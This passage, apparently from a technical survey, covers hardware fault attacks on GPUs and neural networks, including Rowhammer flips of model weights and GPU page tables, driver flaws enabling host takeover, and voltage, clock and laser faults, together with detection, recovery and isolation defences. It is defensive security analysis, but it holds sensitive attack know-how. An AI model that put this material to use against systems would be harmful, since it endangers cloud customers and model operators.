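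A check can avoid the second read if it uses the weights as they arrive for the calculation, as RADAR does. A GPU that serves one user spends most of its time waiting for memory and has spare arithmetic capacity, so the extra additions might slow it down only a little. Li, Rakin and colleagues note that when several inputs share one pass through the weights, one check covers them all. But checking the weights as they arrive requires rewriting the GPU programs for matrix multiplication, which are often part of a closed library such as cuBLAS.

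### The gap between check and use

A bit can flip after a program checks the weights and before the model reads them again, and periodic checks leave a long gap in which this can happen. RADAR closes the gap by checking the weights after they leave the DRAM and before the processor calculates with them.

A separate check is more useful after a calculation than before it. A flipped bit stays wrong in memory until something rewrites the weight, so a later check can still find a flip that affected the answer. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to reverse the flip before the check, which is hard because a vulnerable cell usually flips in only one direction.

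Checking the weights while the model runs protects users only if the service holds back its answer until the check finishes. With one check a second, text would appear up to about a second late. That delay is tolerable for a chatbot but not for a car that has to recognise a stop sign.

### Protecting the reference values and the checking code

RADAR and HASHTAG keep their reference signatures in memory on the processor chip, which Rowhammer does not affect. This is easy for a small image classifier. For 7 billion INT8 weights in groups of 512, RADAR would need

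7 billion ÷ 512 × 2 bits ≈ 3.4 megabytes,

which is a lot of on-chip memory to set aside. HASHTAG needs only one byte per layer, plus a table of 256 bytes that several layers can share.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that their hashes would be safe even in DRAM, because they take up less than 5 kilobytes and so are a very small target. Abumandour and colleagues' success with small arrays weakens this argument. But a random flip in a stored hash causes a false alarm rather than hiding an attack, so the main danger is an interruption.

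Secret keys and orderings are more sensitive, because an attacker who learns them can choose bit flips that the check will miss. They should also stay out of DRAM, where RAMBleed might reveal them.

BARE-AI's monitor needs only a few kilobytes on the chip. Rahaman and colleagues point out that this is small enough to protect with methods whose overhead would be too high for the weights. SECDED would add a few hundred bytes, and three copies of the detector could vote on each result while using less than 4% of the chip's area.

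A software check also has to protect its own code, as BitShield does. Even then, an attacker with the level of control over GPU memory shown in GPUBreach could replace the weights, the code and any reference values stored there.

### Reloading, zeroing or repairing

After an alarm, a system can replace the damaged weights with a clean copy, set them to zero or estimate better values.

| Method | Design | What it needs | Accuracy of ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
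|---|---|---|---|
| Reload | HASHTAG, NeuroPots | A clean copy | Returns to the original value |
| Set the group to zero | RADAR | Nothing extra | 0.18% under attack, 60.7% afterwards, 69.8% originally |
| Reset unusual weights to the layer's average | BARE-AI | The average and spread of each layer's weights | 0.1% under attack, 67.4% afterwards, 69.8% originally |

The last two rows come from different attacks, so they do not show that BARE-AI's method is better than RADAR's.

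Reloading is the only one of the three that restores the exact weights. Reloading 14 gigabytes at 25 gigabytes per second takes about 0.6 seconds. If a check identifies the damaged layer, the system can reload only that layer, which takes about 18 milliseconds for a layer with a thirty-second of the weights. The clean copy needs protection too, for example a signature that the system verifies before loading it.

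RADAR's zeroing works because most weights in an image classifier are close to zero, so zeroing a group does less harm than leaving one huge wrong value. Li, Rakin and colleagues claim in their abstract that accuracy recovers to above 69%, but their results table lists 60.7% for groups of 512 and 66.3% for groups of 128. An attacker could exploit zeroing, because one detected flip in an unimportant weight zeroes the whole group. Zeroing is best used as a temporary measure while a clean copy of the weights loads.

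BARE-AI's repair can only correct weights that look unusual. This works for exponent flips, which change a weight's size, but a sign flip leaves the size unchanged. If a layer's average is close to zero, a large weight looks no more unusual after its sign flips, so the repair may miss it or erase correct weights of similar size.

In one test, 100 sign flips cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 29.3%, and repair raised it only to 46.9%. Rahaman and colleagues also list a recovery figure of 94.1% for the same model and the same accuracy under attack, which is hard to reconcile with the 46.9%. They attribute the poor recovery of language models to errors that build up over many layers and to the loss of the weights' exact values.

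No recovery method prevents further bit flips, so it also makes sense to move the data to other rows or stop the program causing the flips, as suggested for PT-Guard.

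## Keeping users and page tables apart

Containment limits whose data bit flips can reach, on the assumption that some flips will occur. A machine with a GPU has two boundaries to defend, one between the programs and customers that share the GPU and one between the GPU and the rest of the computer (the host). In 2026, three research teams crossed both by corrupting GPU page tables.

### Why a flipped page-table bit is worse than a flipped weight

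A flipped page-table bit can let a program rewrite its own address mappings, as in GPUBreach. The program can then read or change any other program's data on the GPU without further flips, while flipping a model weight changes only one number in one model and doesn't let the attacker read anything. Reloading the weights undoes that change.

Each entry in an NVIDIA page table also records whether its page is in graphics memory or the computer's main memory. An attacker who can write entries can therefore direct the GPU to main memory too, and only the IOMMU limits which parts the GPU can reach.

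GDDRHammer reports that only 9.2% of the observed flips could be exploited this way. But once a usable flip had been chosen, the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials to reach main memory.

A model's weights are much easier to copy than short-lived secrets because the weights stay in graphics memory for as long as the service runs. In the GPUBreach study, Lin and colleagues recovered an encryption key in only 44 of 1,000 attempts, because the key was in graphics memory for about 0.6 milliseconds at a time.

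NVIDIA's driver keeps page tables in regions of their own, and the first region it uses is far from user data. But when that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the same pool of memory as user data, so page tables can end up in rows next to an attacker's data.

### Which boundary failed

| Attack | IOMMU | How the attacker reached the host |
|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer | Off | The GPU accessed all of main memory directly |
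| GeForge | Off | The GPU accessed main memory directly, which led to administrator control |
| GPUBreach | On | The GPU changed data that its driver trusted, which led to administrator control |

Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge work only with the IOMMU disabled, which it says is the default firmware setting. Wan and colleagues' slides on GeForge also list access to main memory only for machines without an IOMMU. On such a machine, nothing restricts the GPU's access to main memory, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can take over the host.

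In GPUBreach, the IOMMU restricted the GPU to the buffers it shares with the driver, but the driver used values from those buffers as copy sizes, loop limits and array indices without checking them. One false length was enough to make the driver write past the end of a buffer, into memory the GPU could not access directly.

Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver trusts the GPU in this way. The code checks some of the values, but only in debugging versions, not in the driver that customers install.

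The driver flaws do not depend on the memory chips. Lin and colleagues confirmed the takeover on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. By simulating the flips, they also confirmed it on two GPUs where they had seen no Rowhammer flips, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card. Anyone who finds another way to control a GPU's page tables could therefore use the same flaws. The attacker must also know where the operating-system kernel is in main memory, which Lin and colleagues assume other known attacks can reveal.

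### What the researchers and NVIDIA recommend

Hu and colleagues recommend ECC only as a stopgap. They see the real solution as better hardware, such as refresh management in future graphics memory. Until then, they want page tables physically separated from user data, or at least placed unpredictably. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the researchers also said enabling the IOMMU can help.

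Lin and colleagues propose similar measures for page tables and add that the driver should treat all data from the GPU as untrusted. They also recommend protecting page tables with message authentication codes, as PT-Guard does, and expect this to stop their attack completely.

NVIDIA has mostly responded by recommending settings. It advised Hu and colleagues to make sure ECC is on in all vulnerable machines. After Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach in November 2025, it replied that it might update its security notice. The August 2026 notice recommends that machine owners configure the IOMMU themselves.

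It is unclear whether NVIDIA has fixed the driver flaws behind GPUBreach. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* describes a May 2026 update that fixed 14 flaws. The Linux version, 590.48.01, is newer than any that Lin and colleagues listed in their tests. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports a September 30 update that covered 98 flaws in the display driver. Some were out-of-bounds writes, the type of error that GPUBreach exploits, but that doesn't show that NVIDIA fixed the ones GPUBreach uses. The GPUBreach method still worked in Lin and colleagues' GPUThor experiments, published in August.

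Even a complete repair would protect only the host. An attacker could still corrupt page tables and take over the GPU's own memory.

### What each kind of isolation protects

Many forms of isolation protect only one of the two boundaries, and several depend on knowing how the memory chip is laid out.

| Defence | Protects other users of the GPU | Protects the host | Knowledge of the memory layout |
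|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced IOMMU | No | From direct access by the GPU | None |
| Input checks in the driver | No | From false data sent by the GPU | None |
| Page tables kept apart from user data | From page-table attacks | From the same attacks | Which rows are physical neighbours |
| Guard rows | If they surround each user's data | If they surround the page tables | Which rows are physical neighbours |
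| Separate DRAM regions | Yes | If page tables have their own region | Where the chip's internal boundaries are |
| Limits on activations | Yes | Yes | Which bank each row is in |
| Hardware partitions (MIG) | Probably | Not on their own | None for the owner |
| One customer per GPU | No other customers to protect | No | None |

### Enforcing the IOMMU and checking the driver's inputs

The IOMMU gives the GPU its own addresses for main memory and blocks access to any that the operating system has not approved. This stops GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host. It does not protect the GPU's own memory, so one customer can still read another's weights.

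Switching the IOMMU on has little downside, although its address translation can slow transfers between the GPU and main memory. Owners should also check its configuration. OSG tells its members to verify that the IOMMU is "actively enforcing DMA isolation", meaning that it restricts devices' direct access to memory. Linux, for example, has a pass-through mode in which the IOMMU is on but lets the host's devices use main memory freely.

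To stop GPUBreach as well, the driver has to check what the GPU writes. Lin and colleagues propose that the driver copy each message into a private buffer, then check every length and position in the copy before using them. Copying first prevents the GPU from changing a value after the check. This should take little time, since the data are mostly short control messages, not model weights. Finding and fixing dozens of unchecked values is a bigger task, and only NVIDIA can do it for the drivers it distributes.

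### Keeping page tables away from user data

Page-table separation protects both boundaries from these three attacks, which all begin with a corrupted page table. The driver would reserve part of graphics memory for page tables and never put user data next to it.

This would need little memory. An NVIDIA page-table entry for a small, 4-kilobyte page takes up 8 bytes, so mapping all of an A6000's memory in such pages takes

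48 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 94 megabytes,

or about 0.2% of the card. Each process has its own tables, so a shared card would need a larger reserve. When the reserve is full, the driver must refuse to create more page tables. If it took more space from the general pool, as it does now, the protection would fail.

It is harder to keep user data out of the rows beside the reserved ones. On GDDR6, Hu and colleagues found that rows with consecutive addresses are often not neighbours on the chip. The true neighbours of the rows they tested were between one and seven places away in the address order. In their attack, a page table was between the attacker's rows on the chip, though not by address. A driver that relies on addresses alone could therefore leave some page tables exposed.

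Separation also doesn't stop an attacker from hammering page tables indirectly. When a program uses an address, the GPU may have to read a page table to translate it, and enough of these reads could disturb other page tables nearby. PTHammer, a 2020 attack, did this on CPUs. Lin and colleagues consider it possible in theory on GPUs but harder, because graphics memory takes longer to respond.

Placing page tables at random requires no map of the chip and makes the attack less predictable, but an attacker who can try many times may still succeed. Lin and colleagues also propose restricting small memory pages. GPUBreach would then need 16 to 256 times as much memory, which is more than most GPUs have, but some accesses to data shared between the CPU and GPU could become up to 256 times slower. The restriction also might not stop GDDRHammer, which worked with the default 2-megabyte pages.

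### Guard rows and separate DRAM regions

A guard row is an empty row between two users' data, where bit flips caused by an attacker's hammering harm nobody. Placing one guard row after every row of data wastes half the memory, and placing two wastes two-thirds. Guard rows waste much less memory if they surround only large blocks.

Guard rows take up more memory on GDDR6 because its row order is irregular, so a single empty row may not be where the defender expects. Hu and colleagues never saw a flip caused by a row more than 20 places away in the address order. A driver without a map of the chip could therefore leave 20 rows empty between users in every bank. This would waste about 2% of the memory if each user had 1,000 rows per bank, but a third if each had 40. The 20-row distance was measured on one card, and other chips may need a wider gap.

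Siloz, a 2023 design for cloud servers, uses boundaries that already exist inside the DRAM to separate virtual machines. Each bank consists of subarrays, blocks of rows with their own amplifiers, and Rowhammer normally disturbs only rows in the same subarray. Siloz gives each virtual machine its own subarrays in every bank, so each machine keeps the speed of accessing banks in parallel.

Siloz stops one virtual machine from corrupting another, and it can also protect the software that manages them. It does not stop a program from attacking the operating system inside its own virtual machine. The cloud operator must know where the subarrays begin and end and allocate memory in large blocks, some of which may go unused. Subarray boundaries may not block every form of disturbance either, because ColumnDisturb, a more recently discovered effect, acts along the wires connecting the cells of a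 column and can reach neighbouring subarrays.

Lin and colleagues think that Siloz and similar CPU designs could protect page tables on GPUs, but only with support from NVIDIA's driver. The driver decides where data goes in graphics memory, so a cloud operator cannot extend Siloz to the GPU without that support.

### Limiting how often a user can activate rows

Memory Band-Aid, a defence for CPUs, limits how much memory traffic each thread can send to each bank. If a thread cannot reach the Rowhammer threshold within one refresh window, it cannot flip a bit on its own, wherever its data is stored. To enforce the limit, the memory controller needs only each request's bank and thread. The same limit protects other users, page tables and the host.

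A strict limit on each user's row activations would significantly slow language models on a GPU. A GDDR6 bank can receive about 400,000 activations per refresh window, and the lowest bit-flip threshold measured on the A6000 is about 12,300. To guarantee safety on its own, the limit would have to be below about 3% of the bank's maximum, and lower still if several users could work together.

A model that reads its weights at the A6000's full speed of 768 gigabytes per second needs more than that. In a window of 32 milliseconds, it reads about 24.6 gigabytes from 384 banks, or 64 megabytes from each. If a row holds 2 kilobytes, the GPU has to open at least

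64 million ÷ 2,048 ≈ 31,000 rows

per bank, even if it reads each row completely before moving on. A limit of 12,300 would therefore reduce the model to about 40% of its full speed, or from 55 to roughly 22 tokens per second for the 7-billion-parameter model considered earlier.

Per-bank limits, like the counters in RFM, treat these harmless activations, which are spread over many rows, the same as 31,000 activations of one row. They make more sense for untrusted programs that need little memory bandwidth.

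BreakHammer, another CPU design, works alongside an existing Rowhammer defence. It tracks which threads trigger most of the defence's protective refreshes and limits how many memory requests only those threads can have open at once. This mainly protects other users from the slowdowns an attacker can cause by triggering refreshes on purpose. BreakHammer works best with defences such as PRAC, whose alerts reach the memory controller. It cannot count the extra refreshes that TRR performs inside a chip, because the controller cannot detect them.

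### Time-sharing, partitions and whole GPUs

Time-sharing leaves every customer's data in the same memory, so it does not protect against Rowhammer. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, which lets several users run GPU programs at the same time, does not stop GPUBreach either. GPUBreach does fail in some virtualised setups where virtual machines take turns on one card. Lin and colleagues explain that the attack needs unified virtual memory, which moves data automatically between the CPU and the GPU, and that these setups currently disable it. This protection is accidental and would disappear if NVIDIA enabled the feature there.

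NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into hardware partitions, each with its own processing units, share of the cache and memory, and path to memory. Because the paths are separate, customers in different partitions should not have data in the same banks, and the card's owner does not need to know the row layout. However, partitions come in fixed sizes, and one customer cannot borrow another's idle capacity. A large model may not fit in a single partition.

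MIG should prevent one customer from hammering another's rows, but Lin and colleagues list its effect on GPUBreach as unknown. An attacker could still try to corrupt a page table within their own partition, and might then reach memory outside it unless the hardware also blocks such addresses after translation. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier attack that crossed MIG partitions. MIG is also found mainly on server GPUs with HBM, where nobody has demonstrated a Rowhammer attack, and most owners of the vulnerable workstation cards cannot use it.

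Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers off the card. This is simple and requires no knowledge of the memory, but the customer pays for the full card even when it is idle.

The cloud operator still has to protect the host from the customer. Customers who run programs in containers share the host's operating-system kernel, so a takeover like GPUBreach would expose everyone on the machine, including customers who do not use a GPU. A virtual machine with direct control of the GPU is safer. It runs the NVIDIA driver itself, so an attack on the driver should give the attacker control of that virtual machine only. The IOMMU must still stop the GPU from accessing other virtual machines' memory.

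Partitions and separate regions for each customer do not help on a single-user workstation, but its host is just as exposed as a shared machine's to malware that can use the GPU. The owner can enforce the IOMMU, but only NVIDIA can make its driver check the GPU's messages and keep page tables away from other data.

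## Voltage, clock and physical faults

Low voltage, a fast clock, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse can make a processor produce a wrong result from correct weights and code. Refreshing the memory or keeping users' data in separate rows cannot prevent this, because the error starts in the processor.

### When a signal arrives too late

A processor works in steps set by its clock. In each step, signals pass through chains of logic gates, and small storage circuits called latches capture the results at the end. The step must last long enough for the slowest signal to arrive. At 1.5 gigahertz, a step lasts 0.67 nanoseconds, which is enough for a chain of gates that takes 0.60 nanoseconds.

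At a lower voltage, the gates switch more slowly. If the chain takes 15% longer, the signal needs 0.69 nanoseconds and arrives after the latch has closed, so the latch may store a wrong bit. Raising the clock to 1.8 gigahertz has the same effect at normal voltage, because each step then lasts only 0.56 nanoseconds.

*Faults That Fortify* (2026) approximates the chance of a fault at supply voltage *V* as

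*P* ≈ e^(−*β*(*V* − *V*_min)),

where *β* and *V*_min depend on the chip. Each equal step down in voltage multiplies the chance of a fault by the same factor. If a drop of 10 millivolts made faults ten times as likely, a drop of 20 would make them a hundred times as likely. On GPUs, slightly low voltage mostly adds small errors to floating-point results, while very low voltage makes the calculation unstable.

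Processors let software adjust the voltage and clock to save energy, which is called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling (DVFS). A chip's switching power grows with the clock frequency and the square of the voltage, so reducing the voltage by 10% saves about 19% of that power. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep these controls, even though attackers can misuse them.

### How these faults differ from Rowhammer

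| | Rowhammer | Low voltage or fast clock | Laser or electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the error arises | DRAM cells | Mainly the processor's logic | Logic or memory near the pulse |
| How long it lasts | Until something rewrites the data | One calculation, unless the program stores the result | One calculation, or until something rewrites a flipped memory cell |
| What the attacker needs | An ordinary program | Usually administrator rights, or a share of an FPGA | Physical access |

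When a calculation goes wrong, the processor writes the wrong result to memory as if it were correct. As with a software overwrite, neither ECC nor a memory tag detects the error.

As Yan and colleagues point out, an attacker with full administrator rights can overwrite the model directly, so they usually don't need hardware faults. Voltage faults matter more on systems that protect customers from the machine's administrator, such as Intel SGX and confidential virtual machines.

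### Lightning

*Lightning* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who controls a cloud server's hypervisor, the software that manages its virtual machines. The attacker cannot read or write the customer's memory but can change the GPU's voltage and clock through NVIDIA's driver. The attacker can cause faults without leaving the permitted ranges, because a permitted low voltage can be too low for a permitted high frequency.

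Random faults on a GeForce GTX 1650 reduced the accuracy of four image classifiers by only 1.9% to 6.8%. When Qiu and colleagues timed the faults to hit the most sensitive calculations, accuracy fell by an average of 64.5 percentage points across the same four networks and three cards (the GTX 1650, a GeForce 1050 and an MX230). The loss was 67.7 points when they tuned the attack to each input and 61.3 when they fixed the timing in advance. With fixed timing on the GTX 1650, the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, fell from 98.2% to 26.3%. In a separate test, the researchers made LeNet-5 give a digit of their choice in 67.9% of attempts.

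The experiments used small networks on inexpensive consumer cards, so they provide little evidence about a language model on a data-centre GPU. But they show that denying the hypervisor access to a customer's memory is not enough to protect the customer's results.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, gives Lightning's average accuracy loss as 69.1%, which may come from a later version of the Lightning paper. The survey still describes the clock controls on NVIDIA GPUs as unrestricted, and suggests that GPU makers could lock voltage and frequency controls as Intel did on CPUs. It says that NVIDIA's published description of the H100 gives no details of how the card manages voltage and frequency, and that it is uncertain how much such faults would affect models on that card. It remains unclear whether newer NVIDIA drivers block the settings that Lightning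 used.

### Plundervolt and Intel's fix

In *Plundervolt*, Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the processor's voltage to corrupt calculations inside Intel SGX. They needed administrator rights on the machine, but SGX is supposed to withstand an attacker who has them. The faults occurred inside the processor, before it wrote the results to memory, so SGX's integrity tags did not detect them. The researchers recovered encryption keys from the incorrect results.

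Murdock and colleagues found faults in multiplications but not in additions or simple bit operations. They suggest that signals take longer to pass through a multiplier, so it is the first circuit that fails to finish within a clock cycle. This could make neural networks vulnerable, because they consist largely of multiplications, but the study did not attack one.

Intel disclosed the flaw in December 2019 and fixed it with two updates. A firmware update disabled the software interface for changing the voltage. A microcode update added the state of that interface to SGX's attestation report, so a remote customer can check that the interface is off before sending secrets. Dark Reading's *Intel Issues Fix for 'Plundervolt' SGX Flaw* lists sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and several Xeon E models as affected, and quotes Intel as saying it knew of no real attacks.

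The fix protects only one platform. It closes one interface on Intel's processors, and reaches each computer through its manufacturer's firmware. Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors also had a separate voltage flaw, covered in Intel's *2019.2 IPU* (2019), that could let a privileged user interrupt service. GPUs and processors from other companies have their own controls and need their own fixes.

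*Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), another survey, describes similar attacks on Qualcomm phone processors. On AMD's Zen processors, however, researchers may be unable to cause usable faults. The voltage changes in steps so coarse that the processor can go from working normally to crashing without passing through the narrow range in which it makes mistakes.

Locking the software interface does not stop an attacker who can reach the circuit board. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes VoltPillager, an attack that sends false commands over the wires between an Intel processor and the chip that supplies its voltage. The survey suggests investigating whether the same method would work on graphics cards.

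### Shared FPGAs

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can configure, for example to run a neural network. If two customers share an FPGA, their circuits are separate but draw power from the same supply. One customer can configure circuits that suddenly draw a lot of power, which lowers the voltage for the second customer. The second customer's signals may then arrive too late, even though no one has changed a voltage setting.

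This attacker does not need administrator rights, and locking the voltage controls does not help. According to *Do Not Trust Power Management*, researchers have mostly studied such attacks between customers on cloud FPGAs. The same voltage drop can also affect a CPU on the same chip as the FPGA. In experiments, it made CPUs skip instructions and corrupted data moving from DDR memory to the processor's cache. Attackers could also time the faults more precisely than by changing the voltage through software.

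A weight can therefore be correct in DRAM but wrong when the processor uses it, so a later check of the DRAM copy would not detect the error. As with GPUs, giving each customer a whole FPGA prevents attacks from other customers sharing it.

### Lasers and electromagnetic pulses

A laser pulse creates electric charge where it hits the silicon, which can briefly switch a transistor or flip a bit in a latch or memory cell. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents in the chip's wires. It is usually less precise than a laser but can often work through the chip's packaging.

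These methods mainly threaten embedded devices, such as cameras. Qiu and colleagues consider them less of a threat to networked systems than attacks that run entirely in software. However, an attacker can study one device in a laboratory and then use what they learn against others of the same model.

A laser can also flip bits in on-chip memory, where RADAR and HASHTAG keep their reference signatures. Designers of devices that face physical attacks therefore need to protect those signatures as well as the weights.

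### Locked controls and sensors

Qiu and colleagues propose that GPUs accept only approved pairs of voltage and frequency. The GPU's hardware has to enforce this, since a hostile hypervisor could bypass a rule in the driver. Safe pairs are also hard to identify. Murdock and colleagues found that processors of the same model failed at different voltages, and the safe limit also depends on temperature and age. A manufacturer would have to test each chip or waste power by leaving a wide margin.

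Restoring the voltage whenever protected code starts is not enough. On the Intel processors that Murdock and colleagues tested, all cores shared one voltage supply, so a program on another core could lower the voltage again after the protected code had started.

Sensors on the chip can detect an abnormal voltage or clock signal whatever its cause, so they could help against software attacks, a hostile tenant on a shared FPGA, or tampering with the circuit board. But a sensor can miss a very short or local voltage drop, and a laser can cause an error without disturbing the supply. An alarm also does not show which result is wrong, so the system has to discard or repeat its recent work.

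### Repeating the calculation

A program can run a calculation twice and compare the results. This takes about twice the work, and both runs must perform the operations in the same order, or harmless rounding differences will look like faults.

Murdock and colleagues suggest running the two copies side by side on one processor core. This works only if the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. That may not be the case, since in one of their experimental setups a multiplication at low voltage always produced the same wrong bit. Running the second copy on another machine, with its own power supply, would be safer.

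A smaller checking model requires less computation. Yan and colleagues report that DeepDyve adds 9.1% to the computation on CIFAR-10. However, a small model can disagree with the main one even when neither has a fault.

Operators have reason to check for wrong calculations even without an attacker, because defective chips also produce them. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

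The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) repeats the latest training step only when a change to the weights looks suspicious, which avoids repeating every step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but an attacker could try to keep the errors small enough to go undetected.

### Checking a matrix product

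Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, which has a much cheaper check. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes it for language models. Take two inputs, the rows of *A*, and a weight matrix *W*, with a semicolon between rows:

*A* = [1 2; 3 4], *W* = [2 1; 0 3], *AW* = [2 7; 6 15].

Adding the rows of *A* gives (4, 6). Multiplying this single row by *W* predicts the column sums of the product:

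4 × 2 + 6 × 0 = 8 and 4 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 22.

Now suppose a voltage fault changes the 15 to 11:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sum | 8 | 22 |
| Sum of the correct product | 2 + 6 = 8 | 7 + 15 = 22 |
| Sum of the faulty product | 2 + 6 = 8 | 7 + 11 = 18 |

The second column is 4 too low. A similar check predicts row sums of 9 and 21, but the faulty product gives 9 and 17. The error is therefore in the second row and second column, and adding 4 to that entry corrects it. Two errors in the same column can cancel in the column sums, but the row sums will still be wrong if the errors are in different rows.

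For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, the product takes about 69 billion multiplications, while predicting the column sums takes 17 million. But when a language model generates text for a single user, *A* has only one row, so predicting the column sums means repeating the whole product. *Not All Errors Are Equal* adds that the checks require extra memory accesses and changes to many GPU programs. It proposes checking only selected operations, which prevented most of the accuracy loss with a fraction of the overhead.

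### Telling faults from rounding

With whole numbers, any mismatch between the two sums proves that something went wrong. Floating-point results contain rounding errors, so the sums rarely match exactly and the check needs a tolerance.

*Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) tested how well a checksum detects bit flips in matrix products in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The usual formula for the checksum's tolerance does not work for large matrices in this format, so Khosla set the tolerance from 20,000 fault-free products run on a Tesla T4 GPU, aiming for one false alarm per million products. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in exponent bits (76%), but none in 600 tests with flips in the lowest fraction bits. Khosla changed bits in finished products of random matrices, so these rates may not apply to real voltage faults.

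Small errors like these can build up in training. Ma and colleagues trained models on 15 machines with real defects and found that the weights gradually drifted from their correct values. On some machines, fine-tuning also produced sudden jumps in the model's error. Khosla reports that a matrix checksum failed to flag the corruption on 14 of these 15 machines, even with 32-bit numbers.

### Which defences also catch a flipped weight

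Suppose Rowhammer changes the weight 3 to 7 before the multiplication starts. The product becomes [2 15; 6 31], with column sums of 8 and 46. The prediction uses the same wrong weight:

4 × 1 + 6 × 7 = 46.

The sums match, so the check passes. This shows that the processor correctly multiplied the numbers it received, but not that they were the right numbers.

Storing the row sums of *W* while the weights are still correct solves this problem. Both sums are 3, so the row sums of the product should be 1 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 9 and 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 21. The actual sums are 17 and 37, so the check detects the error. For a single user, the check also takes little computation. With a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, it needs 4,096 multiplications per input instead of 17 million. But as with RADAR's signatures, the stored sums need protection, and two opposite changes in the same row of weights can cancel out.

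| Defence | Catches or prevents a wrong calculation | Catches a flipped weight |
|---|---|---|
| Locked voltage and clock | Only faults caused through those controls | No |
| On-chip sensors | If they detect the disturbance | No |
| Repeating the calculation | Unless both runs make the same error | Only if the second run uses a separate, correct copy |
| Smaller checking model | If the two answers differ | If the two answers differ |
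| Matrix check using the current weights | If the error exceeds the tolerance | No |
| Matrix check using stored weight sums | If the error exceeds the tolerance | If its effect exceeds the tolerance |
| Checksum on stored weights | No | Usually |

Only the matrix check with stored sums tests the weights and the multiplication together with little overhead. It does not cover the steps between matrix products, such as normalisation, or detect errors too small to distinguish from rounding.

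## Why a fix for one platform does not protect another

A defence that stops bit flips on one machine may do little on another. The argument for this has five premises:

1. Defences differ with the type of memory and its manufacturer.
2. Manufacturers keep the details secret, so outsiders can neither check a defence nor copy it.
3. Nobody can change the circuits of a chip after its sale.
4. Protection varies between cheap and expensive products, and with their default settings.
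5. Engineers design each fix against one kind of fault and one kind of attacker.

If these five premises hold, a good test result on one platform is weak evidence about another, and somebody has to repeat both the test and the fix. All five are at least partly true, but some matter more than others.

### Memory type, manufacturer and processor

The GPUThor experiments give the clearest comparison because Lin and colleagues tried the same attack on many NVIDIA cards. They flipped bits on the four workstation models they studied closely. They also rented further models, listed in an appendix, from cloud companies, tested one gigabyte of memory on each, and found no flips. The table adds the results of the other GPU teams.

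| Memory and generation | Models with flips | Models tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000; GeForce RTX 3060 | A10, laptop RTX 3080 |
| GDDR6, Ada | None | Workstation cards from the 2000 to the 6000, L4, L40 |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 and others |
| GDDR7 | None | Some newer cards, according to Tom's Hardware |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

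Vulnerable cards are not necessarily rare, even though only five GPU models are known to be vulnerable. Hu and colleagues flipped bits on 16 of their 25 cards, all of them A6000s.

Chance is unlikely to explain why some models showed no bit flips in the GPUThor tests. The A4000, the least vulnerable of the four workstation models, had about 73,000 flips per gigabyte. A card a thousand times less vulnerable should still have shown about 73 per gigabyte in an equally thorough test.

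Memory type does not explain all the differences. The A10 and the laptop RTX 3080 showed no bit flips, although they have GDDR6 and belong to the same Ampere family as the vulnerable cards. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two cards may have a different form of targeted row refresh (TRR), or cells that do not flip. They attribute the tracker they studied to Samsung's GDDR6, and another manufacturer's chips may work differently.

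HBM cards have a better record than GDDR6 cards so far, but they are harder to judge because researchers have tested them much less, and these tests include only two models that use HBM. Bits in HBM2 chips did flip on laboratory test boards, so HBM cells are not immune in general. Newer GPUs with HBM3 can also correct errors inside the memory, which hides single-bit flips from anyone testing the card.

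The processor also matters. *ρHammer* (2025) reports tests of the same row addresses on four generations of Intel processors. Its new attack averaged 187,000 bit flips per minute on Comet Lake and 47,000 on Rocket Lake, but only 995 on Alder Lake and 2,291 on Raptor Lake. In the same test, an older attack caused no flips on Alder Lake or Raptor Lake. Someone who tested with only the older attack might have concluded that Intel's newer processors were not vulnerable.

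*HammerSim* (2026) lists other influences, including the processor's clock frequency, its instruction set and how the operating system allocates memory. A test result therefore applies to a whole machine, and the same memory module can produce a different result in another computer.

### A field study of 822 computers

Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues (2026) note in *FLIPPYRAM* that recent Rowhammer studies each tested fewer than 50 memory modules on laboratory machines, and most tested fewer than five. The team instead tested computers that people already owned, by handing out thousands of USB drives with an automatic test. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers.

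The test first tried to work out how each computer maps addresses to memory banks. It then ran up to seven existing Rowhammer tools. Bit flips appeared in 126 datasets (12.5%) from 93 computers (11.3%).

| Memory | Datasets | With flips | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 302 | 82 | 27.2% |
| DDR4 | 502 | 44 | 8.8% |
| DDR5 | 83 | 0 | 0% |
| LPDDR3, LPDDR4 and LPDDR5 | 84 | 0 | 0% |
| DDR2 and unidentified | 35 | 0 | 0% |

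The result for DDR5 looks reassuring at first. If 4% of DDR5 machines were vulnerable, and the test could always detect it, the chance of finding none in 83 datasets would be only

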